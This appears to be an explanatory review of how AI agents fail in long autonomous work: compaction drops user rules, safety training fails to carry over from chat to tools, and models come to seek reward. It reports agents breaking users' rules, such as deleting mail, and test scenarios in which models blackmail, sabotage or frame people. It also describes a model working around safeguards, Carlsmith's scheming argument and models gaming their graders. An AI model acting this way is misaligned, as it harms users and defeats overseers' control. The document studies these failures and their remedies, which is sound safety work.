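GLM broke no rules after compaction in the main experiment, but it broke them 53% of the time when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record came largely from writing summaries that kept the rule, so a developer who kept GLM as the agent but used a cheaper model to write the summaries could lose that protection.

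Violations also depend on how long the summaries can be. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may not be typical of deployed agents.

### What summaries keep

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in longer and more realistic jobs. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Three rules in the prompt forbid the agent from copying the original, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. Although the request for a summary explicitly included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

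Models differed widely. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. About 36% of the rules were left after ten compactions, whereas only about 3% would have been left if every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first. The differences between models help explain why the loss slows down. A model that loses nearly all its rules at once has few left to lose, so the later losses come mostly from models that are better at keeping them.

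The missing rules were hard to detect from the agents' scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the history earlier and more often made no measurable difference to performance. An agent that forgets what it has built can check its files, but the rules against cheating appeared only in the conversation. Losing those rules does not explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead lead to the rules being lost, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in its summary.

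A similar pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions before the agent's history was summarised. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about which features to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summary written to help the agent continue will naturally describe the product, and the agent can continue without knowing what it was supposed to leave alone.

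Summaries kept 81% of the instructions in these coding sessions, but only 17% of the rules that Wang and colleagues inserted into long histories. Most of the summarisers they tested were small open models or simple methods that cut text, and many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, where a formatting rule could easily look irrelevant. The 81% is probably closer to what users of leading coding agents experience, though it still means that about one instruction in five is lost at a single compaction.

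### Local rules and trained-in norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks use rules that an organisation might choose for its own reasons, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. A model's training would not make it refuse to write an email in French. The other four tasks forbid actions that models often refuse without being told, such as revealing a customer's social security number or switching off a security log.

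Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and by 6 for general norms. The smallest rise among the organisation's rules was 33 points, for a rule about where to run database operations, and the largest among the general norms was 14 points, for deleting data from a live database.

This doesn't show that summaries keep general norms more often, because a model that would refuse to reveal the social security number without being told to will still refuse if the summary drops the written reminder. An in-context instruction exists only in the text the model is reading, so compaction can delete it. Compaction doesn't change the network's parameters, where trained-in norms are stored, but the model may still fail to apply those norms in situations unlike those it trained on.

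Yue's instruction is a local rule. Deleting old mail is a normal part of tidying an inbox, and only her request made it wrong to do so without asking. A safety test that checks only for obviously harmful actions would miss this kind of failure and could make compaction look almost harmless.

Where the rule stood in the text mattered as much as what it said. Chen gave three models the same five local rules in different places:

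| Where the rule stood | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

The software carried the system message over unchanged instead of summarising it. Chen's agents obeyed the rule as long as they could read it, unlike the agents that drifted from their goal while they could still read it.

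When a job outgrows the context window, the limits most likely to survive are those the model learned in training and those the software exempts from summarising. The agent may also recover instructions that someone wrote in a file. But people usually correct an agent halfway through a job in an ordinary message, which has none of these protections. These corrections are often the most specific to the situation, so training is least likely to have covered them.

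Compaction removes the rule from the policy's input, and the policy then chooses a different action even though what it has learned has not changed. The agent still pursues the task it was given, and it obeys the rule again once the rule is back in its context. It would therefore be misleading to call this goal misgeneralization.

### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy is to store each rule separately and re-insert it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. The stored rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. The remedy also didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test, they completed 99% of actions that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompressed history.

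Someone first has to identify the rule. Chen's method works only for rules that can be quoted, so it can't protect expectations that nobody has put into words. Wang and colleagues automated this step by having a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90–95% of the rules in their three kinds of conversation. The capture rate was lowest, at 88%, for rules about what actions the agent may take, which matter most for an inbox. The small model adds new rules and skips duplicates, but it doesn't remove a rule that the user later withdraws.

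An agent can still break a rule that is back in view, as happened in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions. The two results may differ because Chen's agents had to make one decision about a clear request, while the email agent worked through a mailbox over many steps and had many chances to delete something. Wang and colleagues' email software carried out every deletion the agent requested. Software that refused to delete anything until the user pressed a button would enforce Yue's rule whatever the summary contained. Such a check is more dependable than putting the rule back in view when the forbidden action is a specific command, but it can't enforce an instruction such as "keep the tone friendly".

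### Rules that weaken while still in view

Agents can also break more rules in longer conversations even when the software deletes nothing. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models in a scripted debugging session. Early in the session, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Between 5 and 25 turns into the session, the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules.

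Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It always followed the instruction to include the incident number. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as conversations get longer, but keep following requirements, and warns that bans on revealing passwords could fail in the same way.

Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models, and the decline in compliance came mainly from the ban on bullet points. Qwen 3.5's compliance with that ban fell from 60% to 10%, Nemotron's went up and down, and Gemma 4 almost never broke it. Except for Mistral's use of code blocks, compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher in the trials without extra material. Qwen also often left out a phrase that it was required to put at the end of every reply. All eight rules concerned formatting,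 so the results provide little evidence about instructions involving passwords.

Gamage attributes the decline to the model paying less attention to the rules as other text accumulates. Another possible explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, which include examples of obeying the requirement to give the incident number and of breaking the ban on bullet points. This would be the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long calculations. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations and suggests testing models late in a conversation that contains no earlier violations. Gamage also recommends repeating the rules at intervals, but does not report testing this.

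Having many requirements at once is a different kind of load. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked coding agents to build the same web service under more and more structural requirements, such as a particular database and a fixed division of the code into layers. For the eight more capable combinations of model and agent software, the average share of checks passed fell by 30 percentage points from the least to the most constrained version.

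Chen cites this study as evidence that agents increasingly violate such requirements, but the agents mostly followed them and wrote software that didn't work. Dente and colleagues scored any program that broke a structural requirement as zero, and removing this penalty reduced the average drop only from 30 points to 28. Outright violations accounted for 1% of failed runs for one of the two models they examined and none for the other. This looks like a capability failure, in which the agents lacked the skill to produce a working service while following the rules.

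#### Telling deletion from weakening

The simplest way to check whether a rule was deleted or its influence weakened is to read what was in the agent's context when it broke the rule. If the rule isn't there, weakening can't be the immediate cause. Timing also helps distinguish the two. Violations should rise suddenly right after a compaction if the rule was deleted, and gradually between compactions if its influence weakened.

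Repeating the rule is a poor way to tell the two causes apart because it may help with both. It restores a rule that compaction has removed, and it moves a rule that is still present closer to the decision. A proper test would vary the presence of the rule and the length of the text separately. Chen's experiment with GLM does part of this. GLM obeyed the rule in both a full history and a summary, and broke it only when it was missing. Nobody has shown the same for the much longer histories in which compaction normally happens, where both causes may operate. In Yue's case, the summary OpenClaw was working from would show whether the instruction was missing or the agent had ignored it.

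## Safety training from chats and short tasks, tested in long autonomous work

A model keeps the norms it learned in training when its context is compacted, but they help only if it still follows them in long runs. Developers have taught these norms mostly in conversation, where the worst a model can do is write something harmful. An agent with tools can also take harmful actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

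### Norms that stayed in the chat window

Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless almost entirely on chats without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used its models to chat. But in tests that combined tools with a fictional dilemma, the new models sometimes took seriously harmful actions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for the cause.

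Each test gives the agent a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent reads company emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail Kyle or accept being wiped. In another, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

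Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such actions by accident, or training for other skills might have encouraged them. The researchers favour the third explanation, that the safety training covered too few situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It would then treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AIs in such stories often do.

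Two results support this. The model misbehaved considerably more often in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced the harmful actions, although the stories didn't target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that later reinforcement learning wasn't to blame, because behaviour improved during it. But the experiment used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training on coding and other skills contributed.

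### Why ten thousand good examples did so little

An obvious remedy is to train on situations like the tests. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an agent faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. For a second set, they generated transcripts with an added instruction to weigh the ethics of the situation, then removed the instruction before training. A third set contained only chats in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

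| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Agent resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent resists and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain transcripts showed the right action but often gave little sign of why the agent took it. An agent that never mentions Kyle's affair may have rejected blackmail, or it may have been busy with the other emails. Both would produce the same transcript, just as both warehouse policies earned ten points. Responses that discuss the ethics rule out the second possibility, which may be why the model learned so much more from them.

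The advice chats are the most informative result about a change of setting, because they involved no tools and the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Norms learned in conversation can carry over to work with tools. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The last step in producing these chats was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the harmful actions fell only to 19%.

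Training on the advice chats also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios resembling the tests brought no improvement there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can therefore improve the test result much more than it improves behavior elsewhere.

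#### Tools that nobody needed

In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to a set of harmlessness chats and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Adding these chats to the training mix still made the model improve somewhat faster on the three tests. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show which helped.

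It does suggest that part of the problem was superficial. A list of tools at the top of the prompt may have been enough to make a situation look different from the ones in which the model learned its norms. That would resemble the maze networks' trouble with starts that had several exits, a feature that never varied in training.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization fits this case fairly well. The model could follow its norms while using tools, since a small amount of extra training got it to do so, and its harmful actions served another goal, often the one in its system prompt. Training in CoinRun taught the agent a misleading proxy, but if Kutasov and colleagues are right, the safety training here taught the right norm for chats and left older habits in place everywhere else.

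### When good influences fail to carry over

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from training on similar material.

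The experimenters trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing AIs that chose the right action, and a second on as many describing AIs that chose the wrong one. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and somewhat better than the third, which had seen no documents. On tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

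The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic's documents described its own model's character at length, and its later training rewarded harmlessness. Good examples early in training may help mainly when later training reinforces them.

Rewarding good conduct directly may work better, though the evidence is also uneven. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved behaviour in subjects it hadn't covered and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile instructions about its persona. The effect was much weaker on two other open models, perhaps because the training data was too poor to teach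 them much or because they had less room to improve.

All of this is about moving from talking to acting, or from one subject to another. Whether a norm lasts through days of work is a separate question, and there is much less evidence on it.

### A model that kept trying

The most direct report is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model acted outside the limits people had set for it, in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, changed both the model and its safeguards, and later restored limited access.

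Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying when it met the same kind of restriction. The extra violations therefore can't come only from longer runs with more chances to go wrong.

This casts some doubt on the earlier models' good record. A model that gives up at every obstacle will stay within its limits whether or not it has learned to respect them. In short tasks, or with less capable models, respecting a limit and stopping when blocked lead to nearly the same behaviour. The behaviour differs once a model is persistent enough to keep going when blocked. Developers who had seen only models that gave up easily could easily have credited safety training for restraint that came from a lack of persistence.

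Long runs also make it harder to define a violation. OpenAI found that each step in a series could look acceptable while the series led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A norm the model learned by judging single requests may be of little use in judging such a series. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole run and can pause it for the user to review. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity.

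#### Remembering what the user asked for

OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the long-running model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The apparent change in the model's willingness to obey was therefore partly a failure to remember its instructions.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much difference memory could make. Suppose a model meets five restrictions late in a run, and each time there is an 80% chance that the relevant instruction still influences it. If the five occasions are independent, the model will act without the instruction at least once in

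$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

of runs. Raising the chance from 80% to 98% reduces this to about 10%. For a model that stops at the first obstacle, forgetting the instruction would hardly matter, so the weakness could stay hidden until someone built a more persistent one.

OpenAI published no figures with this finding and did not say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the model's context. If they were no longer there, the model may have learned to write better summaries or keep better notes, which would help it lose less in compaction. If they were still there, it may have learned to look back at them. The training could also have taught something broader, such as treating old instructions as still binding.

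Asking the model to state the instruction it has just broken would help separate these cases. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could name its assigned goal while still holding most of the wrong stocks, so remembering a goal does not guarantee acting on it. At least one incident OpenAI describes did not come from forgetting, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a safeguard. In another, the user and a benchmark's public instructions disagreed about where to post the results, and the model followed the benchmark. Better memory would help with that only if the model also knew whose instruction took priority.

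### Persistence learned from longer examples

Training on longer tasks is a natural response if short tasks teach a model too little about long ones, but it has other effects. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* examines one of them, a tendency to keep going.

Dang, Just and Jia trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 recorded runs in which a stronger model worked in a command line. They trained four versions, using only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run. Then they gave each version eight attempts at every task in a standard benchmark.

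| Result | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Repairing an old Fortran build | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Writing a simple web scraper | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Editing in a terminal program | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The total barely changed between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, but 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse. Every success on the Fortran build required the agent to recover from an error, because the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The version with the longest training did this far better than the others. On the web scraper, the same version often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting flaw, and then got stuck correcting it or broke the program.

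An agent trained on only the first 4,000 tokens of each run learns about endings only from runs that ended within that limit. That may be why the version trained on the shortest examples gave up too soon. Longer examples include more recoveries, but imitating them doesn't necessarily teach the agent when one is needed.

The evidence for harmful persistence is weaker than for useful persistence. Each task had only eight attempts, so small differences may be noise. The web scraper's biggest drop came at 12,000 tokens, where the runs had not become longer. On the terminal editing task, the version with the shortest training took the most steps. The broader trend is more convincing. Successful runs took an average of 10.8 steps at 12,000 tokens and 12.7 at 16,000, but there were no more successes.

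The researchers raised the 16,000-token version's successes from 110 to 126 by training first on short portions and then on the longer runs that were already most predictable to the model. Using all the eligible longer runs in the second stage gave 123, so most of the gain came from the order of training. The method didn't eliminate every case of persistence, and results on the terminal editing task got worse.

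When the study counts recoveries from errors, it treats a missing file, a syntax error and a permission failure alike. This matters for safety because a refused permission may be a fault in the setup or a deliberate limit, and the two can look the same. An agent trained on examples that always end in success will tend to learn to overcome both. The study didn't measure whether its agents broke any limits, but the persistence it describes is similar to what OpenAI saw in a much more capable model.

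### Goals that reach past the end of the episode

Longer training might also change how far ahead a model's goals extend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Such an AI would need a goal that extends beyond the training episode, because otherwise it would have no reason to give up something now for an advantage after training.

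Suppose *c*ₖ is the value of an action's consequences *k* days later. Training on episodes of *L* days can reward the action only for

$$c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_L.$$

An investment might take 10 points today and return 15 after 40 days. Training discourages it in a 30-day episode, where it loses 10 points, but encourages it in a 60-day episode, where it gains 5 overall. If the return came only after ten years, training would discourage it in both cases.

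Carlsmith concludes that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond the episode, and penalizes it for sacrificing reward within the episode for such concerns. This holds whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. The exception is a model that pursues high reward in order to protect its long-term goal from further training. It would earn as much reward as an honest model, so training would not penalize it.

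Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better. It would need to change less to pursue a goal with no time limit. Carlsmith also has an intuition that a model trained to plan for a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to plan for five minutes, but says this is hard to justify. One possible argument, that a short limit is simpler to learn than a long one, doesn't seem to work.

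Longer episodes can cause trouble even if the model's goal doesn't extend beyond the episode. A model whose only goal is a high reward by the end of a month-long episode has a reason to support any attempt to take control of the reward, if the attempt would increase its reward within the month. Few such attempts could do that within a five-minute episode.

Developers can't run thousands of year-long episodes to train a model to maximize a company's annual profit. They may instead reward short pieces of work by how likely each seems to increase that profit. Carlsmith describes this as deliberately trying to produce a kind of goal misgeneralization, because the developers want the model to care about results that never affect its reward.

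The model may learn to please the evaluator instead of learning a long-term goal. Even if it does learn a long-term goal, the evaluator may be unable to tell which one. A plan that seems likely to make a company successful in three years may also do a lot of harm along the way, and an evaluator judging the plan today can't count harm that nobody has foreseen. Rewards from short episodes are therefore consistent with more possible long-term goals than rewards based on the actual results would be.

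These are arguments about training in general, not findings about any model. Carlsmith also notes that developers might avoid very long episodes by building agents from models trained on shorter tasks. Such agents could still behave in some of the same ways, but they would not have been trained directly on the long-term results their users want.

### Siding with the grader

A reward-seeker, a model that has learned to seek reward from its grader, has a goal that could apply to any task. The grader may be a program that checks code, another model that scores answers, or a monitor that watches the model at work. The model predicts what the grader will reward and acts on that prediction.

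Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward while behaving well, as when it refrains from cheating on a coding task only because a grader would probably notice.

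*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a model's capabilities training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Such examples are suggestive but hard to count, because a model may act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. The researchers therefore changed those beliefs directly. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders prefer a certain way of writing loops in code while the developer prefers another, and the second copy read the reverse. If *f* is the first style, then

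$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developer prefers it}.$$

A model that uses the style 80% of the time in one case and 30% in the other has a gap of 50 percentage points. The two authorities must conflict because, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model told only about the grader's taste might adopt the style because it assumes that users like it too.

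Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional European regulation, stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model didn't just become more obedient to everyone.

Honesty followed a similar pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. An early version behaved much the same whatever the researchers had led it to believe about the grader, but a late version was considerably more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version could therefore pass an honesty test because it had guessed what the test measured.

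The measure also worked on models whose leanings the researchers knew. An open model that another group had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three models were trained to flatter the user, the grader or the developer, and in a set of short coding tasks each sided most with the party it was trained to flatter.

The o3 result shows the effect of more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare short tasks with long ones, or few kinds of task with many. The result also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, but it is only a guess that this explains the difference.

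### What varied training selects

More varied training corrected wrong goals in the grid worlds, and Anthropic found that more varied safety training transferred better. But *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a specialised habit for each kind of task, such as always running the tests after editing code, and also a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The general strategy starts out a hundred times rarer than each habit. Training lasts 1,000 batches, divided equally among *N* kinds of task, and a strategy's weight doubles after every 100 batches in which it earns reward. At the end,

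$$\frac{\text{general strategy}}{\text{specialised habit}} = \frac{1}{100} \times 2^{\,10\,(1 - 1/N)}.$$

With one kind of task, the habit and the general strategy both double ten times, so the general strategy stays a hundred times rarer. With two kinds, it is only about three times rarer than each habit. With ten, each habit doubles once and the general strategy doubles ten times, which makes the general strategy about five times as common as each habit. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one kind of task carries over to the others. If the model had to learn the strategy separately for each kind, the advantage would disappear.

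In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking takes more variety to dominate if it is rarer at the start, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like this one on real training runs.

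Evidence from a real system supports the general idea of selection, though not the prediction about reward-seeking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 training runs and finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps to predict its frequency afterwards, though it can change dramatically during training. The predictions improved when they also included how much reward the behaviour tends to earn. The developers used these predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting, which are much easier to identify than a goal.

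The same arithmetic would also favour any other strategy that works everywhere, including "do what the user and developer actually want". Variety removes proxies that pay off only in some situations, such as running to the right or collecting spare keys. It doesn't decide between the intended goal and seeking reward, since both can survive in every environment. For equally skilled policies that judge the grader correctly,

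$$R(\pi_{\text{grader}}, e) \ge R(\pi_{\text{intended}}, e) \quad \text{for every training episode } e.$$

A policy that pursues reward and one that pursues the designers' goal earn the same reward wherever the grader rewards what the designers want. Where the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker can earn more. A parcel with an early deadline would expose the warehouse robot that ignored its labels, but reward can never reveal that a policy is pursuing reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary would not help either, because it searches for levels where the agent gets less than the best possible reward, and an ideal reward-seeker always gets the best possible reward.

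So the grid-world results don't settle the question for language models. Moving the coin worked because the reward was correct wherever the coin went. Adding a new kind of task for a language model usually means adding a new grader, and some graders will be faulty. More variety can then remove many narrow proxies while also rewarding the model for studying its graders.

Real reward-seekers have some disadvantages, because working out what the grader wants takes effort and the model may guess wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that reward-seeking is just one of several motivations that training could favour, and that none is certain to arise. Developers can also make the intended goal earn more reward in training, for instance by telling the model when a particular shortcut is allowed, so that an obedient model can take it too.

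They can also change which motives a model has when reinforcement learning begins. In the calculation above, if a general strategy of following the developers' intentions began ten times as common as reward-seeking, it would stay ten times as common as long as the graders made no mistakes. On this view, Anthropic's advice chats and constitution documents help by making good motives common beforehand. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

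A reward-seeker would be a different kind of danger from the schemer Carlsmith describes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies usually have no common goal, and many might be content with something easy to provide. Redwood considers reward-seekers and similar AIs more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against, but still extremely dangerous if they become far more capable than people. Longer episodes would reduce the difference between reward-seekers and schemers, because "current actions" could then include a month of work.

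Long autonomous work also gives a reward-seeker less information about what will be rewarded, since people may not check the result for days, if ever. Højmark and colleagues note that even a model trained with a perfect grader could misgeneralize where grading is absent. Researchers could use their measure to test the prediction about variety directly. They would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and compare their grader gaps. Repeating this with short and long episodes would show whether length has a separate effect.
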